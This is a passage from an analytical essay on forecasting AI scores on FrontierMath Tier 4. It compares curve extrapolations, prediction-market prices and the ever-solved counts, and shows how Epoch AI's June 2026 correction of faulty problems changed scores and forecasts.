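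The gap falls by almost two-thirds even though no problem has become easier. A weak model earns most of its base-set points on the easy half. A strong model has solved nearly all of that half, so its remaining failures are on problems as hard as those in Tier 4. A forecaster who measures the gap on weak models and applies it to strong ones will therefore underestimate their Tier 4 scores, as happened in 2026. A wide spread of difficulty within Tier 4 has the opposite effect, because very hard problems keep the score down after the base set is nearly solved.

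Faulty problems also distort the gap. If a model solves 90 percent of the sound problems in the base set and 80 percent of those in Tier 4, the gap is 0.8 in log-odds. If a tenth of the problems in both sets are faulty and the model never gets credit for them, its scores are 81 and 72 percent and the gap falls to 0.5. If only Tier 4 has faulty problems, the scores are 90 and 72 percent and the gap rises to 1.3.

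This effect may have been large on v1. Epoch AI's June 2026 update left only 57 percent of the base-set problems and 62 percent of the Tier 4 problems unchanged. Dividing the v1 scores by those shares gives Gemini 3 Pro 66 percent on the base set and 30 percent on Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 Pro 87 and 60 percent. The gap is then about 1.5 in log-odds for both models. This calculation assumes that neither model earned a point on any problem that Epoch AI later changed, which is probably too strict. But it shows that faulty problems could account for the whole decline between the two models on v1. They explain much less on v2, from which Epoch AI had removed the errors it found. A forecaster in December 2025 could not have adjusted the scores this way.

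The model also assumes both tiers require the same ability. If an AI model has ability θ₁ on the base set and θ₄ on Tier 4, the gap becomes (b₄ − b₁) − (θ₄ − θ₁). It shrinks when a developer improves the skills that matter most for research problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the person who wrote one unsolved Tier 4 problem thought models failed on it because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. A model that learns to check its assumptions could gain more on such problems than on textbook ones.

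A model's abilities can differ between fields. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index, 164 to 167. Two tiers of one mathematics test are much more alike than mathematics and software are, so differences in skill are probably a smaller part of the explanation here.

### The case that tier labels mislead

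A more basic objection is that a score on "Tiers 1-3" does not show which problems a model solved. One model may solve 60 percent of the easier half and 4 percent of the harder half, while another solves 36 and 28 percent. Both score 32 percent overall, but the second is a much better candidate to do well on Tier 4.

In early 2025, people disagreed about which of these patterns applied to o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32 percent overall and more than 28 percent on Tier 3. Epoch AI, using its own setup, found a much higher success rate on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. The essay interprets OpenAI's figures to mean that a similar share of problems in each tier had turned out to need few ideas. It adds that if the next model scored 60 percent, it would be unclear whether the model had improved slightly or had begun to reason like a researcher.

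The labels also describe how hard a problem is for people, though these descriptions vary. Live Science calls the top of the original three tiers research-level, a term Epoch AI reserves for Tier 4. A problem can be much easier for an AI model than its label suggests. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI reports that the problem's author had not known of the preprint. According to Epoch AI, Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote two other Tier 4 problems, judged the models' solutions valid but noted that both took numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

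Tier 4 problems may vary widely in difficulty. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. If both groups were equally hard, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. GPT-5 Pro also did better on the held-back problems, which included five of the eight it solved, according to Epoch AI. The held-back problems may be easier for AI models. If so, early progress on Tier 4 came disproportionately from its easier problems.

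The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, showed how much the spread of difficulty can limit what we learn from a score. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that this was weak evidence of new capabilities. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50. A typical olympiad has two easy, two medium and two hard problems.

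AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in a US competition, and AlphaProof, Google's specialised proof-writing system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad. The 2025 olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so any system that was reliable up to 25 but could not yet solve one rated 50 would have scored five out of six. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, since each model had only one submission and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

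The same can happen on FrontierMath, although it is less likely with 290 problems than with six. A small gain in ability can raise the base-set score a lot if many problems have similar difficulty, and a large gain may barely raise it if there are few problems at the next level. In either case, no fixed rule would convert the change in the base-set score into a change in the Tier 4 score.

### Rankings agree better than levels

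Even so, models that do well on one set mostly do well on the other. The four v1 models in the table rank in the same order on both sets, as do 13 of the 15 pairs of v2 models. The exceptions are Luna and Opus 4.8, which are one problem apart on Tier 4, and Sol and Fable 5, which are two apart. A second run could reverse the order of either pair. This agreement could occur even if the tier labels had little to do with difficulty for AI models, because newer models tend to be better at everything.

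Results on individual problems give stronger support for a shared scale of difficulty. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, AI models had together solved 13 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including 11 of those 13, according to Epoch AI. If its 15 successes had been spread randomly across the 48 problems, about four would have been among the 13. Models therefore solve largely the same problems, as the item-response model requires, although some of the overlap may reflect similar training at the same company.

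A reliable ranking of models helps, but it isn't enough to forecast whether one will reach 90 percent on Tier 4. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to score 90 percent on the base set and to lead on both sets. The model's expected Tier 4 score is 75 percent if it has the same logit gap between the sets as Opus 4.8 (1.1), 80 percent if it has the same gap as GPT-5.5 (0.8), and 90 percent if it has no gap, like Fable 5.

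## October 2025 to May 2026: extending the line of record scores

From October 2025, Tier 4 had enough results for forecasters to plot its record scores against time and extend the line to 90 percent. They no longer had to predict a base-set score first and then convert it into a Tier 4 score.

The table lists the records on the first version of the tier, as first reported. It leaves out Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which briefly held the record in October with five problems solved.

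| Date | System | Solved, of 48 | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 | 6.25% | −2.71 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 | 13% | −1.95 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 19% | −1.47 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 31% | −0.79 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 38% | −0.51 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 family | 19 | 40% | −0.42 |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 23 | 48% | −0.08 |

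Three of the dates are release dates. Gemini 3 Pro was released on 18 November, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. The date for GPT-5.4, 5 March, is from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and the date for GPT-5.5, 23 April, is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The biggest jump came in January with GPT-5.2 Pro. Most of it came from the Pro version, since the GPT-5.2 family scored only 17 percent at its "xhigh" setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

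The seven scores were not all measured under the same conditions, because the token budget rose tenfold between the second and third records. In an Epoch AI experiment on the base set, GPT-5 scored 25 percent with the old budget and 29 percent with ten times as many tokens. A four-point gain on Tier 4 would be two problems, and only three problems separate GPT-5 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5 Pro had also solved six problems in a run through its web app, outside Epoch AI's usual setup, so the old budget probably didn't lower its score much.

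The last record, 48 percent, is a bigger break from the earlier ones. The AI co-mathematician is a group of cooperating agents, some of which search the literature, write code or review the others' arguments, and it could spend up to 48 hours on a problem. It runs largely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *AI co-mathematician* reports that this model scores 19 percent by itself. The other 29 points came from the system built around the model and the extra computing it used. A forecaster predicting the record has reason to include this score, but it is weak evidence of how fast the underlying models were improving.

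### From 48 percent to 90 percent

The simplest extrapolation on the logit scale uses only the first and last records. The logit rose from −2.71 to −0.08 in ten months, or about 0.26 a month. Ninety percent has a logit of 2.20, which is 2.28 above the May record. At that rate, the line reaches 90 percent after 8.7 months, in late January 2027. It reaches 44 of the 48 problems, the number needed for a score of at least 90 percent, about three weeks later. Fitting a line to all seven records by least squares gives the same slope and the same month.

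The item-response model implies a straight line on this scale if the best system's ability grows by the same amount each month and all the problems are equally hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same idea to many benchmarks, placing them and the models on one scale of ability because any single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty and saturates quickly. It extends the trend on that scale at 0.55 units a year. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) lists the logit as a candidate transform for predicting missing scores because it spreads apart scores that crowd together near 0 and 100.

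If the logit grows by a constant k a month, a score p grows by k × p × (1 − p). With k at 0.26, that is 6.6 points a month at a score of 50 percent but only 2.4 points at 90 percent, or roughly one Tier 4 problem a month. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) derives the same relation and compares an S-shaped curve with a straight line on ten categories of tasks. The S-curve had the smaller error in eight of them, with an average error of 2.50 points against 2.83. That advantage is modest, and it supports the S-shape only indirectly because the paper's curves show how a system's score grows with its running time.

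A forecaster who distrusts the logit can extrapolate the number of problems solved instead. The record rose by 20 problems in ten months, or two a month. At that rate, the 21 more problems needed to reach 44 would take ten and a half months, which gives a forecast of March 2027.

Both methods assume that 100 percent is attainable. Someone who believed that a tenth of the problems were faulty, and that models never earn a point on those, would fit an S-curve that levels off at an upper limit L of 0.9:

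p = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is time in months, and t₀ is the month in which the score reaches half of L. The curve can be fitted as before, with ln(p/(L − p)) in place of the logit. This expression is −2.60 for the first record and 0.13 for the last, so k is about 0.27 a month. The curve is at 81 percent at the end of 2026 and then approaches 90 percent without reaching it.

The next table adds an S-curve with a limit of 70 percent and a Gompertz curve, an S-curve in which more of the slowing happens late. All five curves pass exactly through the first and last records, so the second column gives each curve's largest error on the five records in between.

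| Curve | Largest error | Score at end of 2026 | Reaches 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, limit 100% | 7 points | 87% | January 2027 |
| Straight line | 6 points | 80% | March 2027 |
| Gompertz, limit 100% | 4 points | 77% | July 2027 |
| Logistic, limit 90% | 6 points | 81% | Never |
| Logistic, limit 70% | 4 points | 67% | Never |

The standard error of a score near 31 percent on 48 problems is about 7 points, so none of these errors is large enough to reject a curve. The curves that fit best also give the latest dates, or no date at all. I would not read much into that, since their fits differ from the others by only one or two problems.

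Small changes in the data also move the date. The logit line would reach 90 percent in December 2026 if o4-mini had solved two problems in July 2025 instead of three, and in March 2027 if it had solved four. Many forecasting questions close at the end of December, so one problem on the first day of testing could change the answer. Changing the starting point moves the date further. A logit line through the January and April records alone rises by only 0.12 a month and reaches 90 percent in early 2028.

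### Why early scores do not show the upper limit

While a score is far below the limit, the S-curve is almost the same as plain exponential growth:

p ≈ (L × e^(−kt₀)) × e^(kt)

The limit L appears only inside the first bracket, multiplied by a term that depends on t₀. Halving L and moving the midpoint earlier by ln(2)/k (about 2.7 months here) leaves the bracket unchanged. A high limit with a late midpoint therefore fits the early scores as well as a low limit with an early midpoint.

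The limit starts to matter as the score approaches half the limit, where an S-curve is steepest. Growth is fastest at a score of 50 percent if the limit is 100 percent, and at 45 percent if the limit is 90. The May 2026 record of 48 percent had only just reached that region. At that point, the curve with a limit of 100 rises by 6.6 points a month and the curve with a limit of 90 rises by 6.1. To tell the two curves apart, a forecaster would have had to detect a difference of about a fifth of a problem a month in a series that rose by six problems in January and by one in April.

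A program can still fit L to such data and return a precise number, but that number can be wrong. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) tracks growth in a toy system over 500 steps. Over the whole run, a curve that levels off fits better than a power law, which never does. But when the levelling curve was fitted to the first 100 steps and used to predict the other 400, its estimated limit was too low and it underestimated the later growth. In one run its typical error was 484, against 130 for the power law, on a quantity that never exceeded 1,210. The system had not yet begun to level off, so the early data contained no information about where it would.

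That result is a reason to avoid fitting a limit, but it doesn't show that no limit exists. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more. Scores on the original version may therefore have had a limit well below 90 percent, and the curve that levels off at 70 percent may have been the most accurate for that version. A forecaster could have learned this only by checking the problems, not from the seven record scores.

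### What fits to other benchmarks found

Older benchmarks have longer histories, including scores near the top. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the record scores on each of five older benchmarks. It compares the fits by AIC, which combines the size of the errors with a penalty for every extra parameter. A lower AIC is better, but a difference of less than about 2 means little.

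| Benchmark | Records | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Limit of best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | None |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | None |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

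One type of curve fits clearly better on only two of the five benchmarks. The straight line fits MATH better by more than 7, and either S-curve fits GPQA Diamond better by about 13. For the other three, the best and worst fits are within about 2 of each other. The two S-curves are never more than 1.3 apart, though their Tier 4 forecasts above differ by half a year.

The fitted limits are not very reliable. HumanEval's is 104 percent, an impossible score, and a straight line eventually passes 100 percent. Each S-curve has four parameters fitted to only seven to ten records. Krakauer calls the sample small and the results provisional. Tier 4 had seven records in May 2026, as many as MMLU, but all were below 50 percent, so a forecaster had even less chance of finding the right curve for it.

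A limit is easier to estimate with thousands of models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-curves to the near-best scores that models reached for a given amount of training computation. Each curve was fitted to the models of one period, mostly three months long, and tested on those of the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. The main exception was a set of hard competition mathematics problems, where too many new models beat the curve and the boundary kept moving up. The curves relate scores to computation, not time, but the exception is still worrying for forecasts of FrontierMath, because the best mathematics scores of one generation of models were a poor guide to what the next could reach.

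*Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates how useful benchmarks still are, extends a straight line by only 30 days. It gives that projection a weight of just 20 percent in its saturation measure, citing the uncertainty of short-term projections. The Tier 4 forecasts, by contrast, extend ten months of data by eight months or more.

### Counting problems that any model has ever solved

Forecasters could also estimate the next record without fitting a curve, by counting the problems that any model had solved in at least one run. If one model finds the right idea on one attempt in twenty, a slightly better model may find it most of the time. The count may therefore show roughly where the record will soon be.

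Suppose a model solves problem i with probability qᵢ on each attempt. Its expected score on one run is the average of the qᵢ, and the expected share of problems it solves at least once in N runs is the average of 1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N. A problem with q = 0.1 adds 0.1 of a point to the expected score on one run, but the model has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten runs. The method depends on lucky guesses being rare, as they are on guessproof problems.

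In October 2025 Epoch AI applied the method to the base set, starting with 32 runs of GPT-5. A single run solved 29 percent of the problems on average, and the share solved at least once rose to 35 percent with two runs, 39 with four, 43 with eight, 45 with sixteen and 46 with all 32. Each doubling added about one percentage point less than the doubling before, which suggested a limit below 50 percent for that model. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and the model solved none of them.

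Epoch AI then pooled 127 runs of many models and found that together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent. Most of those problems were solved by more than one group of runs, so models from different companies had fairly similar strengths. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model had, probably because it was the only one of these models that could search the web.

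The estimate that less than 70 percent was within reach was partly a guess. Epoch AI expected endless further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent to add about 7 points to the existing 57, making 64. It could not predict well what the other models would add, so it assumed another 6 points, the same as for ChatGPT Agent, bringing the total to 70. Epoch AI also allowed 10 percent for faulty problems, which left about 20 percent that were sound but out of reach. A trader on Manifold saw the article within days and told the others there was "probably some alpha" in it, meaning an edge over the market price.

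For Tier 4, Epoch AI published the count alongside several of the records.

| Time | Record | Ever solved |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, after GPT-5 Pro | 6 (13%) | 9 (19%) |
| January 2026, before GPT-5.2 Pro | 9 (19%) | 13 (27%) |
| January 2026, after GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 (31%) | 17 (35%) |
| March 2026, after GPT-5.4 | 18 (38%) | 20 (42%) |
| May 2026, after AI co-mathematician | 23 (48%) | 25 (52%) |

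The last count is an inference. The AI co-mathematician solved 23 problems, including three that no system had solved before, so the other 20 had already been solved. It missed two more that some system had solved, so the earlier total must have been 22, and the three new solutions bring it to 25.

The record soon caught up with the count each time. Gemini 3 Pro matched October's count of nine within about six weeks, GPT-5.4 Pro passed January's count of 17 in March, and the AI co-mathematician passed March's count of 20 in May. On Tier 4, the count was a decent guide to the record one or two months ahead but no use for predicting it eight months ahead.

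The count leads the record when models solve many problems only occasionally, because the next model can then gain points by becoming more reliable. For example, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4's "xhigh" setting ten extra times on Tier 4, and those runs together solved 38 percent of the problems, the same share that the stronger Pro version solved in one run. If a model solved each problem either every time or never, repeated runs would add nothing and the count would equal the score. The count also grows with more testing, so it is hard to compare between the two sets. This may be why the record took longer to reach the count on the base set, where Epoch AI had searched much harder for solvable problems. In March 2026 the best score there was 50 percent, still below the October 2025 count of 57 percent.

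A later model can still solve problems outside the count, as GPT-5.2 Pro did with four. Epoch AI's article helps to explain this with a simple model, in which a moderate gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of solving a problem. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and an AI model gets each step right half the time. It then solves the problem in one of every 1,024 attempts on average, and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. After 100 failures, a forecaster might well call the problem out of reach. But a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves it in 35 percent of attempts.

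Scores can also rise when models get new tools, as ChatGPT Agent's web search showed, or when Epoch AI corrects a faulty problem that no model could have solved as written. The article's title says "less than 70 percent is within reach for today's models", so the figure was not a limit for 2026.

### The prices of May 2026

On 9 May 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had 33 traders and these probabilities for the best score by the end of the year:

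| Best score in 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 1% |
| 30 to 40% | 3% |
| 40 to 50% | 8% |
| 50 to 60% | 15% |
| 60 to 70% | 30% |
| 70 to 80% | 27% |
| 80 to 90% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% |

The median is about 68 percent, close to the 67 percent that the S-curve with a limit of 70 gives for the end of the year. The other four curves give 77 to 87 percent, so the traders expected a marked slowdown.

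They had some reason to, since the record had risen by only four problems between January and April. The jump in May came from a system with no cap on tokens, which might not count under the question's limit on spending. At least one trader was also following the ever-solved count, and after GPT-5.4's release posted both the model's score of 38 percent and the 42 percent that all models together had reached, neither of which suggests 90 percent by December.

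Even so, a forecast of 4 percent is hard to justify from the record scores. To reach 90 percent by the end of the year, the logit had to rise by about 0.30 a month, only slightly faster than its average of 0.26 since July 2025. If the logit line is right and the only uncertainty is the sampling error in its first and last points, the chance of reaching 90 percent is about 35 percent, or 25 percent if the system needs 44 of 48 problems. A forecaster could lower that to 4 percent by giving the logit line a weight of about one in seven and treating 90 percent as impossible under every other curve. That requires a lot of confidence in a limit or a slowdown, which the scores alone could not establish.

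The 4 percent may not have been a careful estimate. Traders had also given scores below 40 percent a combined 4 percent chance, although GPT-5.5 had almost reached 40 in April and the AI co-mathematician's 48 percent came out in May. In a play-money market with eight ranges, few people bother to correct prices for the highest and lowest ranges that are off by a few points.

Polymarket's 23 percent probability of a score of 90 before 2027 was nearly six times as high. But because the market's rules don't specify a tier, a buyer could hope to win with a score on the base set, where scores were higher.

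The two prices are compatible if a score of 90 percent on either set is enough. If Tier 4 has a 4 percent chance of reaching 90, the other 19 points of Polymarket's price must come from cases in which only the base set reaches 90. Given the gap between the sets for most models, a model that scores 90 percent on the base set would score roughly 75 to 80 percent on Tier 4. Manifold's traders put a 39 percent chance on a Tier 4 record between 70 and 90, so the base set would have to reach 90 in about half of those cases to account for the 19 points. If Polymarket's traders had only Tier 4 in mind, however, the two groups held very different views of the same event.

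## May and June 2026: the test is corrected

On 11 May 2026, two days after those Manifold prices, Epoch AI posted a notice on the benchmark's web page saying that an AI-assisted review of all four tiers had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores on a corrected set after a thorough human review.

That took a month. On 12 June Epoch AI released v2 with a changelog that gives the number of problems it corrected and removed.

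| | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in v1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Unchanged | 172 | 31 | 203 |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent. The flags in the May notice had implied about a third, or 117 problems, which was about 30 too few. A forecaster who read the notice in May and lowered that number to allow for false alarms would have adjusted in the wrong direction.

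Epoch AI repaired nearly all of the faulty problems in the base set but removed 7 of the 19 faulty ones in Tier 4. It gave no reason in the changelog. Research-level problems may be harder to repair. If the result behind a problem turns out to be false, its author may need weeks of new work to find a replacement.

### What was wrong with the problems

Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical" in its newsletter. The changelog does not show how many were in the problem statements, the stored answers or the grading scripts.

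A small mistake can ruin a problem that has a single checkable answer. Suppose a problem asks how many ways there are to paint the six faces of a cube using two colours. The answer is 64 if every face counts separately, but 10 if colourings that differ only by a rotation count as the same. If the author means the second but forgets to mention rotations, the stored answer is 10, and a solver who correctly answers 64 gets no credit.

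When Epoch AI asked Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, for his impressions, he said that the problems he saw "looked like things I had no idea how to solve". That difficulty helps to explain why human reviewers had estimated the error rate at only about 1 in 20.

In January 2026, Epoch AI set a small precedent for v2 by repairing one grader and one problem statement. The fix gave GPT-5.2 Pro two more points, but models that had scored 10 percent or less were never run on the corrected problem statement.

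A forecaster could have learned from the January fix that corrections came as soon as someone found an error, without waiting for a new version of the benchmark, and that they helped the strongest model most. But the fix covered only two of the 48 private problems, so it did not show how widespread the errors were.

### What happened to the scores

Google's AI co-mathematician, which held the v1 record at 48 percent, scored 76 percent on v2. GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting went from 35 to 73 percent. Both comparisons come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the AI consultancy Digital Applied that compiled scores from several sites. The table below adds three more systems. GPT-5 Pro's v2 score is from Epoch AI's data file, and GPT-5.4 Pro's is from The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter about benchmark results.

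| System | Tier 4, v1 | Tier 4, v2 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 (13%) | 8 of 41 (20%) | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 (38%) | 24 of 41 (59%) | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 29 of 40 (73%) | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 of 48 (40%) | 32 of 41 (78%) | 38 |
| AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | 31 of 41 (76%) | 28 |

GPT-5 Pro, the oldest of the five models, gained the least from the corrections. A faulty problem lowers a model's score only if the model could have solved a correct version, and GPT-5 Pro would have missed most of the faulty problems anyway.

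Scores on the base set changed in much the same way. OpenAI had listed GPT-5.4 Pro at 50 percent and GPT-5.5 at 52 percent on v1. On v2, they scored 82 and 85 percent.

Epoch AI reported that the models' rankings stayed similar, and eight of the ten pairs in the table kept their order. In the other two, the AI co-mathematician fell one problem behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5 at xhigh went from one problem behind GPT-5.4 Pro on v1 to well ahead of it on v2.

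Digital Applied concluded from the higher scores and stable rankings that the old errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, and it explained the near-doubling of GPT-5.5's score this way. That is true of problems with a wrong stored answer or a faulty grader. But if the problem statement was wrong, the model solved a different problem in June from the one it had failed in April, and removing a problem the model had failed raises its score without any new correct answer.

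### How much of the gain the corrections explain

The published totals can be used to calculate the maximum number of a model's new points that could have come from corrected problems. Finding the actual number would require comparing the results problem by problem.

GPT-5.5 Pro solved 19 problems on v1 and 32 on v2. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4. Even if all 12 were private, and the model solved every one of them on v2 and kept all of its old points, it would have only 31. It must therefore have solved at least one uncorrected problem on v2 that it had missed on v1.

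The corrections could just account for the score of GPT-5.5 at xhigh. The reported figure is 72.5 percent, or 29 of 40 problems, and the corrections could explain up to 17 + 12 = 29. A score of 73 percent looks like 30 of 41, which would be one too many. The corrections could easily account for the other three systems' scores.

A changed result on one problem is not very surprising, because at least some of the v2 scores come from new runs. Epoch AI's data file lists GPT-5 Pro's run under 12 June. In two runs of the same model on v1, each run solved two problems that the other missed.

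Differences in test conditions may also have contributed. Epoch AI used the same prompt, token budget and time limits for v2 as for the last releases of v1. But the surviving entry for GPT-5.5 Pro's v1 score doesn't record who ran the test or how. GPT-5 Pro's first v1 score came from its web app, where the model could search the web, and Epoch AI graded the answers by hand. The AI co-mathematician took v1 without the usual compute limit.

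GPT-5.5 Pro's gain of 38 points can be split into three steps:

- Removing seven problems raises 19 of 48 (39.6 percent) to 19 of 41 (46.3 percent), a gain of about 7 points, if the model had solved none of the seven.
- Solving all 12 corrected problems would bring it to 31 of 41 (75.6 percent), a gain of at most 29 points.
- The last 2 points must come from a problem that Epoch AI did not change.

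The model probably did not solve all 12. If it solved nine, close to its overall rate on v2, then four more of the unchanged problems must have switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Even then, the corrections and removals account for about three-quarters of the gain.

A rougher method is to predict the v2 score directly by dividing the points a model earned on the old version by 29, the fewest private problems Epoch AI could have left unchanged. This gives 21 percent for GPT-5 Pro, 62 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro and 79 percent for the AI co-mathematician, all within 4 percentage points of the actual v2 scores.

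The method gives 59 percent for GPT-5.5 at xhigh and 66 percent for the Pro version, 12 to 14 points below their actual scores. The sampling error in such a comparison is around 11 points, so GPT-5.5 may have scored low in April or high in June just by chance.

The base set is large enough to check the method's assumption that a model gets no points on faulty problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 145 of 290 private problems on v1 and 235 of 285 on v2. At least 162 private problems were unchanged. If the model was as accurate on those in March as it was on all of v2, it earned about 134 of its 145 points there and the other 11 on the 128 problems that Epoch AI later changed, a success rate of 9 percent. The rate would be lower if some of the corrected problems were among the ten public ones. So the traders who had assumed that a model almost never gets a point on a faulty FrontierMath problem were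 close to right.

### Why a low record can hide high ability

If models almost never get a point on a faulty problem, nearly all the faulty problems will be among those that no model has solved. To someone who sees only the scores, they look like the hardest problems on the test.

Let u be the share of problems that no model has ever solved, and e the error rate as before. If models never earn points on faulty problems, the chance that an unsolved problem is faulty is e/u. In May 2026, AI systems had together solved 25 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, so u was 23/48, or 48 percent. A forecaster who thought the error rate was 10 percent would have given each unsolved problem a 21 percent chance of being faulty. If e is instead one third, the share of problems that Epoch AI flagged in May, the chance is 70 percent.

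Between 17 and 19 of the private problems were faulty, depending on whether Epoch AI corrected either of the two public ones. As few as four of the 23 unsolved problems may therefore have been sound. AI systems had together solved just over half of the uncorrected tier, but perhaps 86 percent of the problems that could be solved as written.

The base set looked much the same even earlier. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems at least once, leaving 125 unsolved. Epoch AI later corrected or removed between 118 and 128 private problems. The unsolved and faulty problems must overlap heavily, though not completely, since models did get a few points on faulty problems. Most of the problems that looked out of reach were probably faulty, whereas in October Epoch AI had assumed that 10 percent of the problems were faulty and estimated that another 20 percent were sound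 but out of reach.

In early 2026, an automated account persuaded by those October figures bet No on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* It argued that current systems would level off around 70 percent and that reaching 80 would take a "qualitative leap".

Faulty problems also made progress look slower than it was. A perfect solver that got no credit for them could have scored only 29 to 31 out of 48 on v1's private problems, or 60 to 65 percent, so models had less room to improve as they neared that limit. GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.4 Pro by one problem on v1 and by eight on v2. Luck may explain part of the difference, but the faulty problems caused some of the slowdown that traders saw between January and April.

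### Revising the forecast

A forecaster could have used the notice on 11 May without waiting for v2. If a third of the problems were faulty and gave no points, the record of 48 percent corresponded to 72 percent on the sound ones. To reach 90 percent, the logit then had to rise from 0.94 to 2.20. At the v1 trend of 0.26 a month, that takes 4.8 months, so the forecast reaches 90 percent in early October 2026 and 95 percent by the end of the year.

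If only four-fifths of the flags were valid, the record corresponded to 65 percent, and the line reaches 90 around the second week of November. Both dates fall before Manifold's question closes at the end of December. Its traders had given a score of 90 or more a 4 percent chance two days earlier.

Once v2 was out, the cleanest approach was to discard the v1 scores and fit a new line to scores on v2. This was possible within about a week of the release, though with few models. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored 20 percent, GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scored 59 percent, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April, scored 78 percent. Between the first and last of these models, the logit of the score rises by 0.41 a month, and the line reaches 90 percent around the start of July. Sampling error alone makes that date uncertain by about two and a half months in either direction.

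A forecaster with only one v2 score could have kept the v1 slope and started the line from that score. The AI co-mathematician's 76 percent has a logit of 1.13. A line starting there in June reaches 90 percent 4.1 months later, in mid-October. If it starts in May, when the system's v1 result came out, it reaches 90 percent in September.

This calculation illustrates in hindsight how the correction changes the old forecast, and it is deliberately cautious. It leaves out Claude Fable 5, which was already at 88 percent on the day v2 came out. It also keeps a slope that was too low because v1's faulty problems had compressed the later scores.

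| Scores used | Starting point | Logit rise per month | Reaches 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 only | 48%, May 2026 | 0.26 | January 2027 |
| v1, adjusted for a third faulty | 72%, May 2026 | 0.26 | October 2026 |
| v1 slope, v2 level | 76%, June 2026 | 0.26 | October 2026 |
| v2 only | 78%, April 2026 | 0.41 | July 2026 |
| v1 joined to v2 | 76%, June 2026 | 0.35 | September 2026 |

The last row shows the forecast from adding the v2 score to the end of the v1 series. The AI co-mathematician's logit rises by 1.2 between May and June, equal to nearly five months of progress at the old rate, although nobody had reported a better system. A forecaster who fits a line to the joined series treats this rise as progress and projects it forward. The resulting date looks reasonable beside the others only because two errors partly cancel. The v1 scores understate how fast models were improving,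 and the jump between versions then overstates it. In another case, the errors might differ more in size.

Refitting also raises the question of the new upper limit, because the audit may have missed some errors and a forecaster in June could not know how many. If two of the 41 problems were still faulty, a perfect solver could score 95 percent, and a model could miss two sound problems and still score 90. Five faulty problems would put 90 percent out of reach again. As of 17 November 2026, Epoch AI's changelog listed no further corrections.

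### Which version a question counts

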